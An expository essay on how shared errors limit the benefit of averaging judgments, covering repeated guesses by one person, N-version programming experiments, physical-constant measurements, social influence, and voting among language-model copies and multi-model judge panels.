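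With unlimited guesses, one person's average has an error of μ² + τ². Averaging one guess from each of 1 + σ²/τ² different people gives the same error. In the casino data, with learning removed, τ² was about twice σ², which gives the one and a half people. The number of people equals 1/ρ, the same ceiling that applied to the effective number of votes, where ρ is here the correlation between two guesses by one person.

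Suppose the tram line will cost 1,000 million, and everyone who estimates it uses the same out-of-date price list, which makes estimates 60 million too low on average. Each person's lasting habits move their estimates up or down from there, typically by 100 million. Their estimates also vary from day to day, typically by about 70 million. A single estimate then has an expected squared error of 60² + 100² + 70² = 18,500, so it is typically wrong by about 136 million.

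| Estimates averaged | Typical error if all come from copies of one person | Typical error if each comes from a different person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 million | 136 million |
| 2 | 127 million | 105 million |
| 9 | 119 million | 72 million |
| No limit | 117 million | 60 million |

Averaging two people does better than averaging any number of copies, because copies keep the full 100 million that comes from lasting habits. Neither average removes the 60 million, because the price list misled everyone. The 2015 casino contest had a large error of this kind. The geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses, the natural average on a logarithmic scale, was 41,278, but the container held 22,186 chips.

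### How large the occasional part is

The table depends on how much of the variation between answers comes from lasting differences. Kahneman and colleagues found that occasion noise was smaller than the differences between individuals in every case they reviewed where it had been measured. In one experiment, people rated how trustworthy a set of faces looked, then rated them again a week later. Stable pattern noise was the largest kind of noise and occasion noise the smallest. Stable pattern noise was also the largest when people judged twice, a week apart, how severely to punish the defendants in ten personal-injury cases.

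Kahneman and colleagues have less direct evidence about professionals. In a study of federal judges who sentenced the same sixteen defendants, each judge saw each case only once, so nobody could measure how much a judge would have varied. They reason that if all the pattern noise had been temporary, a judge who sentenced the same defendant twice would have given sentences about 2.8 years apart, on average. They find that implausible and conclude that most of the pattern noise was stable. They call their general conclusion tentative because few studies separate all the components of noise.

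Software developers who estimated the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average. If Hugh's cost estimates vary that much, averaging his copies' estimates would be well worth doing, although it wouldn't remove the errors he makes every time.

### Assuming that the first answer is wrong

People may get more from a second guess if they make it in a different way. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Afterwards, 51 students dated the events again. The other 50 saw their first answers, assumed each was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether it was too early or too late, and gave a new date.

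A second estimate can be worse than the first and still help when the two are averaged. If the tram line will cost 1,000 million and Hugh first says 800 million, a second estimate of 1,300 million is further from the truth, but the average is 1,050 million. Herzog and Hertwig show that if the second estimate is on the other side of the truth, the average is closer to the truth than the first estimate as long as the second is less than three times as far away as the first. A second estimate on the same side helps only if it is closer than the first.

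The students' first answers were typically wrong by about 130 years. Averaging them with a second answer given without rethinking reduced the error by 0.3%, and averaging them with a rethought answer reduced it by 4.1%. Averaging them with another student's first answer would have reduced it by 7.1%, so a rethought answer helped roughly half as much as another student's answer. For about a quarter of the students who followed the rethinking steps, the averages were less accurate than their first answers.

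A student's two answers fell on opposite sides of the true date 7.9% of the time in the plain group and 13.6% of the time in the rethinking group. Answers from two different students did so 17.6% of the time. Even different students usually missed in the same direction, which suggests that they shared a good deal of error as well.

The claim that rethinking beats a plain second answer has not held up well. Herzog and Hertwig calculated each student's median improvement over the 40 dates, which is zero for anyone who leaves more than half of their answers unchanged, however much the other answers improve. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with measures that don't depend on how many answers stay the same, and the difference between the two groups disappeared. They suggest that people have some sense of when they can't improve an answer. In their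 reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite this critique among the studies in which averaging one person's guesses increased accuracy. Both sides therefore accept that averaging helps but disagree about whether the instructions to rethink add anything.

Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, compared rethinking with a strategy closer to splitting up a question. They had 285 people estimate facts about ten animals, such as how long a giant panda lives, and then guess again. Before the second guess, some followed Herzog and Hertwig's steps. Others thought of two similar animals they knew more about, estimated the answer for each, and used those figures to revise their first guess. A control group received no strategy. "Fermian" refers to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for making rough estimates by breaking problems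 into parts.

In every group, the average of the two guesses was closer to the truth than the first guess on only 52–54% of questions. Which strategy worked best depended on how the results were averaged. In ordinary averages over all participants, thinking of similar animals reduced the error by 3–4%, and rethinking did no better than the control. When Gomilsek and colleagues left out the most extreme fifth of participants at each end, as Herzog and Hertwig had done, rethinking did best. With either strategy, participants would have gained more often by asking another participant than by asking themselves again.

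If Hugh estimated the cost of his tram line from the costs of lines in other cities, he would be using the similar-animals strategy. But a copy of Hugh could look up those costs, while the participants had to rely on what they already knew.

Gomilsek and colleagues also asked people for a range around each guess that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The ranges contained it only about a third of the time, for both first and second guesses. Answering again, with or without a strategy, did not reduce this overconfidence.

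### How a fresh copy would differ

A person who answers the same question twice, unlike a fresh copy, may remember the first answer. Kahneman and colleagues note that professionals who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier judgment, to save effort and stay consistent. For example, a teacher who rereads an essay after seeing the excellent grade she gave it last week is unlikely to change the grade much. Experiments without a delay between the two answers therefore probably make one person's answers look more consistent than those of separate copies would be.

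Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that waiting helps because people forget their first answer and what they were thinking when they gave it. The results of the animal experiment fit this explanation. Participants who could not see their first guesses gave second guesses on the other side of the truth 12–20% of the time, compared with 7–13% for those who could. The best available figure for a fresh copy may therefore be the casino estimate for unlimited waiting, which puts one person's worth at a little less than two people's.

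But waiting changes more than memory. Someone who answers again after three weeks is in a different mood and has read different newspapers. If all of Hugh's copies start from him as he was one morning, they share that morning's mood and have the same article about an over-budget tram project fresh in their minds. The resulting errors would vary as occasion noise if one person were questioned on different days, but the copies have them in common. In this respect, the experiments with a delay overstate how useful copies would be.

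It's hard to say how much this matters, because much of a person's variation has no known cause. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of 79 people who memorised lists of words in 23 sessions. The factors the researchers measured, including sleep, alertness, time of day and practice, explained only 11% of the variation in a given person's performance. Copies that start in the same state might therefore soon diverge.

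Hugh may also gain least from his copies on the subjects he knows best. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen. Averaging one person's answers improved accuracy, and averaging different people's answers improved it more. In a second experiment, participants first did twelve practice rounds, learning the right answer each time. They became much more accurate, but each person's answers then varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging across people still did.

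Most of these tasks also ask for a single number that people can guess quickly. Estimating the cost of a tram line takes many steps, and copies of Hugh could differ at any of them. One might start with the track and another with the street, and the one that starts with the street might think of the pipes. Longer work could therefore vary more than a quick guess, as the software developers' estimates did. It could also vary less, if Hugh always works through the same list in the same order. To find out, someone would have to ask people what a project involves, wait until they had forgotten their answers, ask again, and measure how often a person who left something out the first time left it out the second time.

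## How independent separate experts turn out to be

Hugh's copies compare poorly with an adviser whose mistakes are unrelated to his, but he may not be able to find such an adviser. The engineers he could consult took similar courses, read the same journals, and hear about one another's estimates. How much he loses by consulting copies instead of real experts depends on how many mistakes the experts share.

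### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some of the best evidence comes from software, because a program written once can be tested on a million inputs. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs for the same job, all the programs run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped this would protect against design mistakes, and they calculated the benefit by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg.

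Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and all worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities.

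A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set of 200, because using the same set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust. They counted any discrepancy as a failure.

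Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input roughly 125 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs also failed on all of them. Several other pairs never failed on the same input.

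The published counts also show how often a system of three voting programs would have failed. The table gives this failure rate, averaged over every possible choice of three programs. A system fails if at least two of its programs fail.

| Three programs that vote | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Three copies of one program | 702 |
| Three different programs from the experiment | 37 |
| Three programs with the same failure rates that fail independently | 1 |

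Voting among programs written by different programmers removed about 95% of failures, while voting among copies of one program would have removed none. But the three-program systems still failed more than thirty times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently.

This large discrepancy comes from a small correlation. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input only about 1.8% of the time, so the correlation was roughly 0.02, compared with 0.56 for Hugh's copies. Such a small correlation had a large effect because the programs rarely failed. If two advisers are each wrong one time in five, a correlation of 0.02 raises the chance that both are wrong from 4% to only 4.3%. The experiment is therefore worrying for anyone who needs a nearly perfect system, but much less so for Hugh, who would benefit from advisers as independent as these students.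 He can't assume he will find such advisers, because the programs had already passed tests that removed most ordinary mistakes, and their task had a definite right answer, unlike many of the judgments in a transit plan.

### Why people who never met fail together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and their preliminary analysis suggested that about half involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, since the specification was clear on both points. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who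 had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

Two programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The programs failed together because the faults affected the same inputs.

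Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theory in 1985 that accounts for both kinds of coincidence. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often people would fail together if their errors were independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even people who never communicate will fail together more often than that.

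This is the varying-accuracy model that we used for Hugh's copies, except that θ is now the share of people who would get a question wrong, rather than how often Hugh would. Hugh may forget the water pipes nine times out of ten, while only a fifth of engineers forget them. His copies would then nearly always share that omission, but two engineers usually would not.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to people who use different methods. Each method has its own θ, so a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance in the formula. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

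Suppose half of a city's projects involve hidden work under the street and half involve unfamiliar technology. Advisers who price a list of parts are wrong on 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and advisers who compare the project with past ones have the reverse error rates. Each adviser is wrong on 20% of projects overall, so two independent advisers would both be wrong on 4%. Two advisers who price parts are both wrong on 5%, but one of each type are both wrong on only 3%, because their methods have opposite weaknesses. If both methods tend to miss the hidden work, combining them will not bring shared errors below the rate for independent advisers.

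### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested careless programming. In their view, a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They pointed to their own experiment, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

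About four years after the original paper, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures were independent. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Their own programs had lower failure rates than the programs in those earlier UCLA experiments for which figures existed.

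Knight and Leveson's best reply to their critics was a replication. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. According to Knight and Leveson, these programmers had used a method close to the one the critics recommended. Voting again helped a great deal. A single program failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, while a system of three voting programs failed on 0.02%.

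The same programs had been much worse at an earlier stage, before their final acceptance tests. Kim, Vouk and McAllister's *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* reports failure rates from almost zero to 64% at that stage. Five of the 20 programs failed on 58% or 59% of inputs, which suggests that they shared a major fault, although similar rates alone don't prove it. Kim and colleagues found that a voting rule using each program's past reliability did better than a simple majority, even when failures were strongly correlated.

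One of the critics' objections was that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs were wrong, even if the programs gave different wrong answers, which would at least provide a warning. This objection is stronger for systems that can stop safely. The Swedish signals, for example, turn red when their two programs disagree, which stops the trains. An aircraft usually has to keep flying, so Knight and Leveson's definition makes more sense for its controls.

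The critics also reasonably objected to the use of students, though their own programmers were students too. Knight and Leveson replied that professionals might make fewer random mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes could be shared ones. Nobody had tested this. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures, perhaps because the people who write tests overlook the same things as the people who write programs. Hugh has this problem when one copy checks another, and the study suggests he would still have some of it if he hired a stranger to do the checking.

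Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that separate programmers make some of the same mistakes. Each experiment used only one small program, so they don't give a general figure for how many mistakes are shared, and the correlation may differ in other work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. An airliner's critical systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is too long to test.

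### Physicists who stopped at the expected answer

The programmers worked in isolation, but most experts know what their colleagues have found. The history of physics shows how this can affect results, because later measurements are often precise enough to reveal how wrong the earlier ones were. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, reprinted 2002) compared successive measurements with the uncertainties that physicists had stated at the time. The later values fell outside the earlier error bars far too often.

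Their best-known example is the speed of light. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac (2022) gives the main results from the 1930s and 1940s. The last column compares them with 299,792.5 kilometres per second, the value an international body adopted in 1957.

| Published | Measured by | Speed (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ± 6 | −18.5 |
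| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ± 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

The first four results are all too low by similar amounts. Their average, 299,773, is 19.5 too low, and averaging reduces the squared error by only about 1%. Pooling their results helped these physicists no more than averaging the estimates of three copies who had all forgotten the pipes would help Hugh.

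In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the available measurements of the speed of light into a recommended value of 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. The true value was about four of these standard deviations away, which should happen by chance less than once in ten thousand times. Looking back in 1957, Birge counted eight results from six investigators using four different methods, and found that they agreed about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied. This excess agreement is a numerical version of the "dissent deficit" seen earlier among voters.

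Different methods should have gone wrong in different ways. According to Birge, a precise experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value, and the investigator looks for sources of error until the result is close to it, and "then he stops!" Each correction may be perfectly justified, but the decision to stop looking depends on what other people have found. Isaac points out that Birge also contributed to the false agreement by dividing the 1935 observations into good and bad ones and basing the uncertainty on the good ones. The spread of all the observations was about 13, and the 1935 result differs from the modern value by only about 1.4 times that amount.

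The correction to the accepted speed of light came partly from people trying to measure something else. Carl Aslakson was using radar to measure distances, and his results disagreed with ground surveys. He checked his equipment and calculations and, as a last resort, worked out what speed of light would remove the discrepancy. Mary Jane Camplair, who analysed the same problem separately for the US Army Map Service, got almost exactly the same figure. The radar users could check their results against the surveyed distances, which did not depend on the accepted speed of light.

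Experts can also share an input without copying one another's results. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. In another case that Henrion and Fischhoff mention, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had found an explanation in the experimental methods.

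Striking cases like these are easier to remember, so they could give an exaggerated picture. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) avoids this problem by analysing 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as a normal distribution predicts. This confirms that experts in many fields understate their uncertainty, but it doesn't show how often they share an error, because two laboratories can disagree by that much only if their errors are different.

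Historical records show how far experts were from the truth, and sometimes that they were all wrong in the same direction, but they seldom show whether the cause was imitation, a shared input or a shared theory. To separate these causes, researchers have to control what each person sees.

### What happens when people see one another's guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of twelve, the students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. They answered each question five times and were paid for each answer close to the truth. After each round, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's guesses for others, and nothing for the rest.

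When the students saw other people's guesses, their own moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth often fell near the edge of the range of guesses or outside it. The students also became more confident than when they saw no one else's guesses. Someone who then consulted such a group would hear twelve similar, confident answers and could easily mistake them for independent confirmation.

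The individual students did benefit. This follows from the identity for averages. If the spread of a group's guesses shrinks while the error of their average stays the same, the typical guess must have become more accurate. Social influence can therefore make each adviser more accurate while making their agreement less informative. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, likewise found that people's estimates improved after they saw other people's. The improvement was about the same whether they saw all the estimates or just the average.

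Lorenz and colleagues' data also show how much error people share before they influence one another. Their geometric mean of the students' first guesses was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. This may explain why collective error fell slightly when students saw the group's average. That average was the arithmetic mean, which a few very high guesses had pulled upwards, so it drew the other guesses in the right direction.

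Later work suggests that such details decide whether influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results with a mathematical model and concludes that influence is neither good nor bad in general, because its effect depends on how accurate and varied the group is at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 people in total and finds that the effect depends on the combination of the initial guesses and how much a few people dominate the network.

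These experiments can isolate the effect of influence, which the record of physical constants cannot. But the participants were mostly guessing at facts they barely knew, and they could not exchange reasons, unlike Iris and Jill, the experts in Wright's example who agree because they have learned from each other.

### Different people checking the same answer

People who never see one another's views can still share errors if they all start from the same source. Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in people checking an AI system's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The participants first said how likely each answer was, then saw the answer of the language model GPT-4, and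 then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

After the research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Half of them had also received research questions that the model suggested for checking its answer, but they chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. If participants had accepted every answer the model gave, they would have been right 75% of the time.

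Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. This can be a reasonable basis for becoming more confident, because if a search sometimes exposes a wrong answer, a search that finds nothing is some evidence that the answer is right. The participants' research had some value, since they moved further towards the model's answers when these were right than when they were wrong. But they seem to have overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake. Experts who looked at the twelve questions the model got wrong thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

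The experiment also gives some idea of how alike the participants were. In a statistical model fitted by Recchia and colleagues, the probabilities that people gave to the right answers varied about three times as much from question to question as from person to person. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern, in which some questions are hard for nearly everyone. But part of the pattern must come from the language model, because everyone who faced a given question saw the same answer from it, right or wrong.

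Specialists might have caught more of the errors, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results may not apply where checking is easier. They also had no group that did the research without first seeing the model's answer, so we can't tell how many errors such a group would have caught. Still, the result suggests Hugh should be careful about how he consults the bus operator. If he shows her his itemised list and asks whether it looks right, she may look up every item on it, find nothing wrong, and approve a total that leaves out the pipes. He would learn more by asking for her estimate before she sees his.

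## Experiments with language models: one model repeated, and panels of several

Unlike Hugh, a language model can be copied exactly. It is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run it as often as they like. Each run starts in the same state and has no memory of the others. Researchers can therefore ask many copies of one model and several different models the same questions, and compare how often each group shares a mistake.

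The copies do not all give the same answer, because a language model chooses each token, a small piece of text, by a random draw that favors likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on an unlikely one. One early draw can lead to a different calculation and a different result. Mistakes that depend on the draw correspond to Hugh's slips, and those that occur regardless of the draw correspond to his systematic errors.

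### Voting among copies

The simplest way to use the copies is to let each work through the problem and take the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. In its best-known early success, in 2022, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with a single attempt and 74.4% when the most common answer from 40 attempts was used, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Current models solve nearly all such problems at the first attempt, but the result showed that many of PaLM's mistakes were slips.

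Voting across repeated attempts corrects a model's reasoning errors better than its gaps in knowledge, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of earlier work. Reasoning errors tend to differ from one attempt to the next, so the vote removes them, while a gap in knowledge produces similar errors every time.

The *Guide* also states that accuracy keeps rising as votes are added, with little gain after about 40. This holds only for questions where the model's most common answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote of 64 attempts with a single attempt on hard science problems. For the small models it tested, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on most of the problems.

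Someone who knew in advance which questions to vote on could avoid this harm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated that perfect choices would have given two very small models between 9% and 74% more correct answers than a five-way vote on every question. A practical rule based on signals from the model's first attempt saved much of the computing but was only about as accurate as always voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* also tried two rules that needed little computing, and neither prevented the harm.

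Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error its copies share. They gave 15 freely downloadable models 529 questions requiring rough numerical estimates, and collected about 350 answers per question from each model. The true answers ranged over more than a hundred powers of ten, so they measured errors in powers of ten too. They then split each error, much as we did for Hugh's cost estimates, into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a random remainder. In the typical model, the common part accounted for 91% of the variation in error.

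Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been purely random on every question, the same averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. Their errors were correlated because every copy misjudged the same questions in the same direction. The copies exchanged no information, and the random parts of their errors were unrelated.

For comparison, the Leuven students who guessed again immediately repeated about 80% of their squared error. The questions were too different for this to prove that models repeat themselves more than people do. Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, which resemble the casino's task, and the common part on those was only about three-quarters. Fifteen questions are too few for a precise figure, but the drop shows how much the result depends on the questions.

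Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own. Three rounds of this reduced the spread of answers by 93% but did not reduce the shared error, much as the Zurich students' estimates converged without becoming more accurate. Raising the temperature, which makes the copies' answers more varied, changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this reasoning on and off in the same models and compared about 75,000 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A majority for a wrong answer therefore looks more convincing when the models reason first.

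The damage was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the vote could have changed the outcome. Althoubi then tried giving more weight to answers that showed signs of confidence. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat an ordinary vote. One such sign, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, tended to be higher for correct answers with reasoning off and for wrong answers with reasoning on.

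### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when a task consists of small steps that the model nearly always gets right. Christiano's reliability amplification, in which three copies vote on each decision, was designed for such tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a similar design on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

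A fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, handled each move. It saw the overall strategy, the present arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the arrangement that would result. The system kept asking new copies until one reply was k votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong copies give the same wrong reply, the right reply wins with probability

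pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose each copy errs once in a thousand moves. Without voting, a run of 1,048,575 moves is virtually certain to fail. With a required lead of two votes, an error gets through about once in a million moves, so the run still fails about 65% of the time. With a lead of three, an error gets through once in a billion moves, and the run fails about 0.1% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

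The formula assumes that every move is equally easy. If the model chose the same wrong move 60% of the time from even one position, the right move would win that vote only 23% of the time, and the whole run would probably fail. In a trial on 10,000 random positions, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice and found no position where it erred both times. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

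To limit such errors, the system discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked another copy before counting votes. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model often rambles and then garbles its answer. An earlier version tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but clearly reduced the number of moves on which both of the first two votes were wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, there would have been at most one or two such moves. With the earlier version and no tight limit on length, there were many more.

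This is the best demonstration so far that copies can check one another through a very long task. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the copies only had to carry it out. None of them had to notice that something was missing from the list of steps, as the water pipes are missing from Hugh's. In a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, the researchers also let copies split up the problem and vote on how best to split it and how to combine the answers. This is much closer to a tree of copies, and they call the results promising, but multiplication has known rules for splitting up the problem, unlike estimating a tram line.

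### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether asking a different model, rather than another copy of the same one, brings in different mistakes. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time.

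On a second ranking, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that both answered wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Some of this excess is unsurprising because a well-written exam question includes a tempting wrong option, which would also make people's errors match more often than chance. The rankings contain no human answers, so the 60% figure shows that models share many errors, but not whether they share more than people would.

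Models from the same company, or built on the same design, matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure removes this expected agreement:

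similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also registers near misses. When models from different developers were compared with others of roughly equal accuracy, similarity was higher among the more accurate models.

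Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. As models improve, questions with a wrong official answer will make up a growing share of their remaining errors, and every good model will be marked wrong on the same ones. But faulty keys are unlikely to explain all the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong answer, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

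Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the test. A marker that holds a false belief will accept the same belief from others, just as a copy of Hugh approves an estimate that leaves out the pipes.

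Goel and colleagues also studied training a stronger model on a weaker model's answers. The stronger model gained more when the two had made different mistakes before training. This is a correlation across pairs of models, and Goel and colleagues point out that showing that the difference caused the gain would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do.

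### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli used nine models from seven companies as judges, and together they counted as about two effective votes. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

Each judge was wrong on roughly a third of the pairs, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one pair on average. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two further sets of 1,000 pairs, the effective number of independent judges was again between two and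 two and a half, and the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different companies than between judges from the same one, at 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The most closely correlated pair came from Anthropic and Google. Rewording the instructions or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46, which fits Althoubi's finding about copies.

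A panel with a small effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check labels on online shopping data, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Its value came from the few judges that made different errors from the rest. Kohli's comparison also relies on hindsight, since someone without the correct answers would not know which judge was best.

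In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used a larger panel of 32 models on the same kind of task and still obtained only about two effective votes.

### Comparing models with people

Kohli puts the effective number for human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. Kohli simulated the human panel by drawing ten labels for each pair of sentences from the hundred that people had given, treating all the annotators as interchangeable. The simulated panel therefore represents a new random group of ten strangers for each pair. Ten people with the same training who labeled all 1,000 pairs might share more errors.

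The two panels also differ slightly in size, so correlations give a clearer comparison. An effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for ten people implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between two people's errors. For the models, the correlation was 0.33 to 0.39. At these correlations, a panel of such models would be worth at most about three independent votes, however large it was, while the limit for people would be between six and twelve.

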